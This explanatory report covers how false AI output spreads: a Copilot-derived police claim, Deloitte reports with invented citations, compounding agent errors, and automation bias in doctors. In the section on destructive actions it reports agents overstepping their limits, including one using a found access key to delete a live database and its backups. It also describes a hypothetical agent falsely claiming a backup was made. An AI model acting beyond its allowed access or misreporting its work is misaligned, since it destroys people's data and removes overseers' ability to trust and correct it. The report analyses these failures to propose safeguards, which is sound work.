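| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

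All seven errors made the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans look more dangerous. Careless mistakes would normally include some that understated the disorder or the danger. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and the Home Affairs Committee agreed. Neither found evidence that antisemitism motivated the recommendation.

But Copilot may have contributed more than one error in eight. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of that material went into a letter that the gold commander at the time sent to the advisory group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. The committee did not publish which claims came from Copilot, so nobody outside the investigations can measure its share. By 10 October the force had spoken to the Dutch police and told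 the group about Amsterdam, so the ban would probably have happened without Copilot. Copilot's text may still have made a weak case look better supported when the chair was asking for clearer reasons.

### How the claims gained credibility

People can lose track of where a claim came from even when no AI is involved. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about how many the Dutch would have needed over several days. The number may instead have come from the Dutch commanders, who told the inspectors they remembered telling West Midlands Police that 5,000 officers had been on duty in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team. The force's own records of the briefing put the number in Amsterdam at about 2,000. Whether the 5,000 figure began as an estimate or a misunderstanding, the report presented it as fact.

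The record of the video call had similar problems. Nobody recorded the call, and the chief inspector took notes by hand. He typed them into an email eight days later and did not keep the originals, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. Guildford told MPs that the Dutch had described people being thrown into the river. The committee lists the same claim among the questionable contents of the 10 October letter, some of which came from an AI search. Without the original notes, investigators cannot easily tell whether a claim came from a Dutch officer, from Copilot, or from one and then seemed to come from the other as well.

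Copying also makes a single source look like several. The West Ham match appeared in an email, a tactical plan, a briefing and a report, so an officer who compared any two would have found that they agreed. But agreement is evidence only when the sources are independent. Suppose each of two sources is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. If the second source copied the first, both will be wrong one time in ten, and further copies won't lower that rate.

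The same thing can happen when people vouch for each other. Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, told MPs he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, though he was still making inquiries. Guildford's confidence rested largely on the chief inspector. When Kohler asked whether the disputed events had happened, Guildford repeatedly said he trusted the chief inspector's integrity. But an honest officer can mishear a colleague, so the chief inspector's integrity was not evidence of what happened in Amsterdam. In the same session, Foster quoted at length from a Dutch government inspectorate's report that contradicted the police account.

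The claims also gained authority from the document they appeared in and the people who presented them. A Copilot answer comes with a standard warning that AI makes mistakes, but the same sentence in a police intelligence report seems to have been professionally checked. Cooke noted that the police sent unusually many representatives to the group's meetings, that their rank was unusually high, and that the force argued so emphatically that members had "little or no option" but to accept a ban. South Africa's Cabinet, which twice approved a draft AI policy containing fictitious references, may also have assumed that the officials who prepared it had checked it.

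People also tend to check a claim less when it suits them. Lord Mann had travelled to Amsterdam, met the mayor and the police chief, and written a report on the disorder. Roberts received the report but did not use it in the risk assessment, because he thought the force's direct conversation with the Dutch police, an unrecorded call, had superseded it. He had tried several times to discuss the report with Lord Mann, but the two never spoke. Guildford said his force never received the report, but Lord Mann had told him there were different versions of what had happened. The force also consulted local Jewish representatives too late to hear their objections before it recommended the ban.

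Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes the remedies in the inspectorate's final report, published in September. Chief constables would have to put robust quality checks on intelligence products made with AI. New guidance for safety advisory groups would tell members to declare where they had used AI and have a person verify the output. A declaration would let later readers know that text came from AI, as long as it stays attached when someone copies the text. West Midlands Police has gone further and barred AI from similar intelligence work. But a ban alone looks like a weak safeguard if the Copilot search was already unauthorised.

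### When the references come last

The police copied a false claim from one document to the next. In two reports by the consulting firm Deloitte, the false material was in the references, which are supposed to let readers trace a claim to its source.

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by a colleague. The review also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In October the department replaced the review with a corrected one, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte also agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations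 had not changed.

Rudge told the Guardian that the corrected version often replaced one invented reference with several real ones. This suggested to him that the original claims were never based on any particular source. If he is right, the authors or the model wrote the claims first and found references afterwards, whereas readers assume that the writer read the source before drawing the conclusion.

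Deloitte's explanation of a similar problem in Canada fits that pattern. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the firm nearly C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan. In November 2025 the Independent, a local news site, reported that the plan cited research papers that did not exist, some attributed to real researchers. Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the plan, only "selectively" to support a small number of citations. Even this limited use was risky, because in Naboulsi's tests, described earlier, models fabricated more when asked for citations.

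Deloitte stood by its Canadian recommendations, just as Guildford had told MPs that the West Ham match had "no material impact" on the police report. Such statements can be true, but if a conclusion stays the same when its references are removed, those references did not support it. The governments that bought the two reports had paid partly for evidence, and they could not know that some of it was missing until someone looked up the sources.

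Specialists found the errors in both Deloitte reports only after the governments had published them. Publication lets outsiders check a document, but it also lets other people and AI systems use it as a source. The Australian review was public for about three months before the corrected version replaced it. In that time, a model with a search tool could have retrieved it and repeated the invented court quotation with a genuine link to a government document. Retrieval normally reduces guessing, but here it would have supplied the false statement, and a reviewer who opened the link would have found the quotation there. Nobody has shown that this happened. If it did, correcting the department's website would not have removed the quotation from documents that had already repeated it.

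## What happens when AI agents act on false outputs?

Police officers passed the invented West Ham match along for seven weeks, and any of them could have stopped it. When an agent acts on a false output, there may be no person checking it first. The agent can delete a file or send a message within seconds, and then base its next step on the result.

### Where a false belief can enter

An agent works in a loop, in which it observes, plans a step, calls a tool such as a search engine or an email system, and reads the result, until it reports that the job is done. Lin and colleagues call the agent's working picture of its surroundings its "belief state", which the agent updates on every pass. They write the plan as p = Φ(b, g), where b is the belief state and g is the goal, and the action as a = E(b, p). Because both the plan and the action depend on b, one wrong entry in the belief state can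 spoil the plan or the way the agent carries out a good plan.

Suppose the care company gives its regional manager an agent that can search documents, change room allocations and email families. She asks it to find rooms for twelve residents while builders repair the second floor. A false belief could enter at any of these points:

| Part of the loop | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Perception | The agent reads the inspection report for a different building |
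| Memory | It saves the note "third floor safe" without a source and reuses it months later |
| Planning | It leaves out the step of checking fire safety |
| Tool call | It enters room 317 instead of room 371, or calls a booking tool that does not exist |
| Message to another agent | It tells the agent that orders beds that the manager has approved the move |
| Final report | It tells the manager that it checked every room |

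The first five rows match the five kinds of agent hallucination that Lin and colleagues distinguish: perception, memorisation, reasoning, execution and communication. They split reasoning hallucinations into misunderstanding the goal, dividing it into the wrong sub-tasks, and planning a sub-task badly. A missing sub-task is especially hard to notice because if the agent never checks the fire doors, its records contain no false sentence about them for a reviewer to find.

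Most software relies on packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download from public collections. A model can invent a plausible package name, and a coding agent can then try to install it. Usually the installation fails, and the agent can use the error message to correct itself. But if an attacker has already registered that name and filled the package with malicious code, the installation succeeds, and the agent treats this as confirmation that the name was right. Checking that the package exists would not catch the problem, so it is safer to let agents install only packages from an approved list.

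### How errors add up over many steps

The simplest estimate of an agent's chance of error assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the agent gets each step wrong with probability p, its chance of making at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A check that removes 80% of errors lowers the error rate to 0.2% per step and the chance of at least one error to about 10%.

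In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to a given level. If the agent gets each step right with probability a, that chance falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(a) steps. At 99% accuracy, it falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.8% after about 346, so a small gain in accuracy allows much longer jobs. But an even chance is too low a standard for a high-stakes decision. To keep a 95% chance of a flawless run, an agent with 99% accuracy can take only five steps, and one with 99.8% accuracy only 25.

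The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant and that the agent never recovers. It also counts every error equally, although many do no harm. If only one error in ten is harmful, the chance of a harmful error in 50 steps is about 5%, not 39%.

Errors also tend to cluster. At a 1% error rate, 50 steps produce an average of half an error. If errors come in groups of five, because one false assumption spoils several steps, only about 10% of jobs contain any, compared with 39% if errors are independent. But a check that relies on the same false assumption may miss the whole group, and repeating the job may not expose the assumption either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated attempts by AI models at the same tasks. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about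 60% expected if they were independent. Two matching runs by the same agent are therefore weak evidence, as are two police documents that copied the same Copilot answer.

The error rate can also change during a job. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made at least one mistake.

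To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted a chosen share of wrong totals into the models' own histories. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They scored only whether the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop was not just old mistakes carrying forward. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason in writing before they answer did not. GPT-5, a 2025 model of this type, completed over 2,100 steps in one go.

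Models that reason in writing can still become less accurate when given a longer task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a short series of steps or one twice as long. Accuracy on the opening steps, which both versions shared, was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause, although they added only 144 tokens for the first model. Splitting a long job into short ones may therefore make each step more reliable, and it also creates points at which to check the work.

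Researchers disagree about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a job goes on. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. But in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR found that the tasks models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. A constant rate predicts that they would be about three times shorter. Ord later concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

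Zhao shows that a falling average risk of failure does not establish that an agent becomes safer as it runs, because hard jobs tend to fail early and leave mostly easy ones. Suppose half of all jobs carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 10% risk. At the start, the average risk is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard jobs have failed, so 87% of those still running are easy and the average risk is about 2.2%. A manager who saw only the average might trust her agent more the longer it ran, even though its risk on that job had not changed.

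Agents recover from some mistakes. METR compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model with those by a newer model and found that the newer one was much better at changing its approach instead of repeating failed actions. But agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback, which limits recovery from the worst errors. A failed installation produces an error message, but when an agent deletes the wrong database records, the database returns a success message because the deletion itself worked.

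### Do other agents correct the error or spread it?

Many systems use several agents, partly in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three. Each chain wrote about one of ten subjects, such as DNA, black holes or the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent received the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The chains used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct and produced 1,250 answers.

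Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into single claims and scored each claim for hallucination from 0 to 1, using both a language model's judgement and a comparison with reference facts. The average score is not the share of claims that were false. In three-agent chains, it fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

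Both results can be true because the later agents removed good material along with bad. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of claims were corrected, 19.4% were false claims that were weakened, 21.3% were false claims that survived, and 7.3% were false claims that got worse. Agents deleted 11.4% of claims outright, and in 3.8% of cases they spoiled or needlessly removed a correct one. Deleting a sentence can improve a hallucination score even if the sentence was correct and important, such as an inspector's warning about fire doors.

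Part of the improvement came from changing models along the chain. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents, and LLaMA's equals the final score of the three-agent chains, so GPT-5.3 must have gone first in the main runs and LLaMA last. GPT-5.3 scored 0.422 in the main three-agent runs, but 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last in a separate comparison that varied the order. That suggests that reading other agents' answers accounts for a fall of roughly 0.09, and the switch to LLaMA for much of the rest. GPT-5.3's accuracy was about the same in either position, so the small loss of accuracy in the main runs may be due to LLaMA.

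*Hallucination Cascade* also describes chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but reports no results for them. It therefore can't show whether longer chains keep improving or how they handle a planted error. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may split claims wrongly, their reference facts may be incomplete and their judging model may be biased. They also tested few models and subjects and left out deliberate manipulation. The agents only rewrote explanations, and none had to act on an answer before the next agent could correct it.

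Studies that plant a falsehood find that it spreads much more. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for running teams of agents by giving the first agent an outdated notice about where to find some data. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in systems where some agents were assigned to review the work. In the framework LangGraph, a falsehood that began with the supervising agent reached the whole system, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of it. Delaying the correction from step 2 to step 6 increased the contaminated work from one round to almost four.

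Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's own instructions, which agents have good reason to follow. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of how a trusted premise spreads than of whether agents would notice another agent's mistake. A wrong company policy or an outdated file location could spread the same way.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), which has the same lead author as *Hallucination Cascade*, helps to reconcile the two findings. Six agents exchanged answers to general-knowledge questions over five rounds. Without interference, hallucinations fell slightly, to 0.94 times their starting level. They rose to 1.28 times that level with planted falsehoods, and to 1.45 times with a corrupted judge (the agent that assesses the answers). Agents can correct one another's random mistakes, but they do badly when the source they all trust is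 wrong. Of the individual defences tested, checking claims against outside evidence reduced hallucinations the most.

More capable models may not help. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the layout of agent networks affects safety, reports that large models agreed almost completely and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. A larger model writes more persuasive reasons for its answer, so the next agent is more likely to defer to it.

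Some widely repeated figures overstate the problem. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and design. It reports that teams of agents working separately "amplify" errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They cannot be ratios of failure rates, because single agents already failed on about 53% of tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) nevertheless sets the larger figures beside a formula for the probability of failure.

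That formula is still useful for planning. If five agents each do one part of a job with a 2% chance of error, the chance that at least one part is wrong is about 10%. A coordinator that catches 80% of the errors lowers that chance to about 2%. The coordinators and debating agents that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested reduced factual errors by much less, 22.7% on average and 31.4% in financial analysis, where the agents could compare structured numbers. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent.

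### When the action destroys something

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking a developer's live system for the test environment. The title of Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, quotes the AI's own report, roughly "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups saved only part of the data. The mistake led the agent to run the command, which worked because the agent had unrestricted access. With access only to the test environment, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

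Excessive access played a larger part at the start-up PocketOS in April 2026. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Opus in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted the database and its backups. Nobody needed to grant the agent access to the database, because the key was in files it could read. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), the agent then apologised. Such an apology is also model output and doesn't assure anyone that the agent will act differently next time.

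A third case probably began with a mistake about what a folder contained. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the computer. A program that deletes everything in a junction can therefore delete files it was never meant to touch.

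Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another case of broad access. An agent with access to the production server reportedly wiped a finished season, erasing months of work and leaving the show unable to air.

These cases are too few to show how often agents cause such damage. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases that involved no attacker. But Cyera sells data-protection products, and even an accurate count would not give a rate without the number of jobs agents completed safely.

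False reports can do similar damage more slowly. Suppose the care company's agent says it has backed up the residents' medical records when it has not. The manager then approves deleting the old system. She has the authority to make the final decision, but the false report has removed her reason to hesitate.

A more accurate model makes destructive mistakes rarer but doesn't limit the damage when one occurs. Tighter permissions do, even when the model is wrong for a reason nobody predicted. They cannot prevent every harm, because an agent needs some permissions to be useful. The care company's agent must be able to change room allocations, so it can still put a resident in the wrong room.

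### Safeguards before and after an action

The most dependable safeguard is to give the agent only the access its job requires. An agent that answers questions about a database needs permission to read it, but not to delete it. Test and live systems should have separate keys, and neither key should be in files that the agent can search. The company should enforce these limits in the database or operating system. A written instruction such as "never touch live data" works only if the agent follows it and correctly recognises which data are live, and Claude Opus 5 was wrong about which data were live.

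Before an important action, the system should check the agent's assumptions against the facts. For example, a program can look up the database's name and stop if it is not on the list of test databases. Asking the model whether it is sure is a much weaker check, because its answer comes from the same assumptions that produced the plan. The program should check again after the action. If the agent reports copying 4,000 records, the program can count the records in the new location. For the fire doors, the equivalent is to reopen the inspector's report or phone the building before any resident moves.

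A preview shows what a command would do without carrying it out. For the 48,000 files, a preview listing each file's full path could have revealed that many lay outside the intended folder. The system that will perform the action should produce the preview, because one written by the model may repeat the model's mistake, such as "I will now clear the test database" when the command would clear a different one. The system must also carry out exactly the action it previewed, since the agent could otherwise change the command afterwards.

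An agent's actions should be reversible where possible. An agent can move files to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them, and an email system can wait ten minutes before it sends an agent's message. Backups should have their own access keys, and someone should regularly restore one to check that it works. But a company can't take back an email once a family has read it, and it may not be able to recover a payment. Moving a frail resident back to her old room doesn't undo the distress of the first move.

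Long jobs also need a check after each stage, in which a program or person confirms what has actually happened and starts the next stage from that confirmed record. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest that an agent works better from a correct record than from one full of its earlier mistakes. Starting from the confirmed record also gives the agent less old text to process and makes an early error less likely to spread to later stages.

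The usual safeguard for irreversible actions is to require a person's approval. This works only if requests are rare enough for that person to read them properly. Someone who reviews 300 requests a day, of which 1% are wrong, sees only three bad ones. She learns that approving is nearly always right, and she has other work to do, so she may stop reading carefully. This is approval fatigue, a form of people's general tendency to trust machines too readily.

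Asking for approval less often can therefore make an agent safer. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and only five are irreversible. If a manager must approve all 50, she may skim them and catch only 20% of the errors. The chance that an error gets through on at least one irreversible step is then about 4%. If she approves only those five and catches 80% of the errors, the chance falls to about 1%. These catch rates are invented, and a company would need to measure its own, for instance by mixing harmless false requests in with the real ones. If the manager caught errors equally well either way, approving the other 45 steps would take more of her time but would not make the five irreversible ones riskier.

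A request that says only "Approve room changes?" gives the manager almost nothing to assess. A better one would list the twelve residents and their new rooms, include the inspector's latest entry for the third-floor fire doors, and identify which parts of the move the company could not undo. She could then see that the doors had failed their test without relying on the agent's account.

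## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

An approval request that quotes the inspector's entry protects the residents only if the manager reads it. Researchers in aviation first described this problem, known as automation bias, long before chatbots existed. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how researchers later found the same bias among doctors who used decision-support software.

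*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, distinguishes two errors. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as the regional manager does when she moves twelve residents after reading that all fire doors passed. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem the machine did not flag. If the summary had left out the fire doors, the manager might never have asked about them.

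Researchers know much more about commission because it is easier to test. They can plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. To measure omission, they need to know what the same people would have noticed without the machine.

Reviewers also reject correct output, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups discounted correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. To know whether its reviewers help, an organisation therefore needs to count the correct answers they reject as well as the errors they catch.

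### Doctors with deliberately flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

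Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

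The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the no-AI baseline. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the trial also can't show how much the course helped, though it evidently didn't help enough.

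Reviewers miss errors in drafts too. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which doctors checked AI-written replies to patients' messages. On average, they missed two thirds of the replies that contained errors. Their task is closer to the assistant's job in the care home, where the text was already written and only needed approval.

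Counting the AI errors that doctors accept can exaggerate automation bias, because doctors make some of the same mistakes unaided. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* by having an AI assistant produce suggestions even when the doctor could not see them. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and a computer randomly assigned whether the suggestions were visible. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 74.6% of cases when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they could not.

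When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% when they couldn't. So more than two thirds of the apparent deference would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study suggests over-reliance but doesn't establish it. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

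With real patients, ignoring good advice may be the more common mistake. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. About half had a language model built into their records system, which showed a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

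The experts judged that 716 of the 1,000 decisions on whether to follow the advice were clinically unjustified. They doubted the advice itself in only 82 cases, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned sound advice that the clinicians mostly failed to use.

The Kenyan trial may also show errors of omission. Clinicians without the tool identified more people at risk of type 2 diabetes than clinicians with it, possibly because some of those with the tool waited for it to flag the risk. But Agweyu and colleagues compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance.

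### Experience, time and persuasive explanations

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers staged the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a hospital.

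Motivation probably also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Three others used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks. Results from online workers may therefore overstate the problem among professionals, but the doctors in Pakistan, who were professionals working on diagnoses, still lost 14 points.

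The evidence on time pressure is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes earlier findings as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, slightly more than the median consultation of 11 minutes in the Kenyan clinics, and many still followed bad advice.

There is better evidence that reviewers miss errors when correcting them takes effort or when their attention is divided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research from aviation, medicine and the military, in which people were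 most likely to skip their own checks when they had many other demands on their attention. A manager with a full inbox has those demands even without a deadline.

Language models also supply something that many older systems lacked, a readable argument for the answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

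| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short justifications | 65% for the first one listed | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

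Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the model's mistakes. The last column gives little support for that conclusion, because radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

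The list of five diagnoses seems to have done the most harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. That would be an error of omission caused by output that appears more cautious than a single answer. But GPT-4 also failed on different cases in each format, and radiologists might have made some of the wrong diagnoses without it.

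Whether an explanation helps may depend on how easily the reader can check it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. For example, the explanation "The doors passed, see page 31" would direct the manager to the sentence that proves the summary wrong. A paragraph on the building's strong safety record would make the claim more convincing without helping the manager check it.

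*Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested the common suspicion that a model's assured tone makes automation bias worse. A rating from outside the model may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models' judgements. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues.

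### Does the reviewer add anything?

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make decisions worse overall if she changes even more correct answers to wrong ones. To test whether review helps, researchers need to compare a person alone, a model alone and the two together. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 such experiments, which were published between 2020 and mid-2023 and mostly studied older kinds of AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores.

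On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two of the three tasks in a study by Cabrera and colleagues. All three tasks used the same design and an equally accurate AI. The table shows the results for those two tasks alongside results from two trials of doctors.

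| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues, median scores) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis with a customised GPT-4 (Everett and colleagues, mean scores) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |

People who were good at identifying birds also seemed to know when the AI had misidentified one. With hotel reviews, people who were close to guessing overruled the AI without a good basis for doing so.

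*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores, although the model alone scored far higher than they did. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 doctors on the same cases, using a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case independently, then set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed. This closed most of the gap between the doctors and the model alone, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. But in 8% of the cases where the doctor answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after the doctor consulted the AI.

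Results for generative AI in general are broadly similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their earlier work with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second result is based on only 171 comparisons, because most studies never measured the AI alone. Excluding unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20.

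AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. That model found no wrong figures in the extracted results, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different models can make similar errors.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly biased against the combination. If two performers are equally good, one will usually score higher in any given experiment by luck, and the combination is then compared with that higher score. An organisation would have to choose between them before seeing the scores. The effect is probably too small to explain the combination's large losses where the AI was clearly better.

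Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, make a stronger objection. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which participants were told whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 items with no practice. Participants therefore had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI.

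When participants saw explanations but no results, the human-AI combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they saw both, the combination seemed to do better (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the contrast. The contrast still matters for workplaces, because many reviewers never learn which of the outputs they approved were false.

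### The case for deferring to the model

If a model is more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer may do more harm than good. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues made this argument about medicine in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They expect AI alone to become better than doctors, with or without AI, at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by guideline and managing chronic disease. A doctor who stays involved to correct the AI's errors would then be "likely to worsen rather than improve" its performance.

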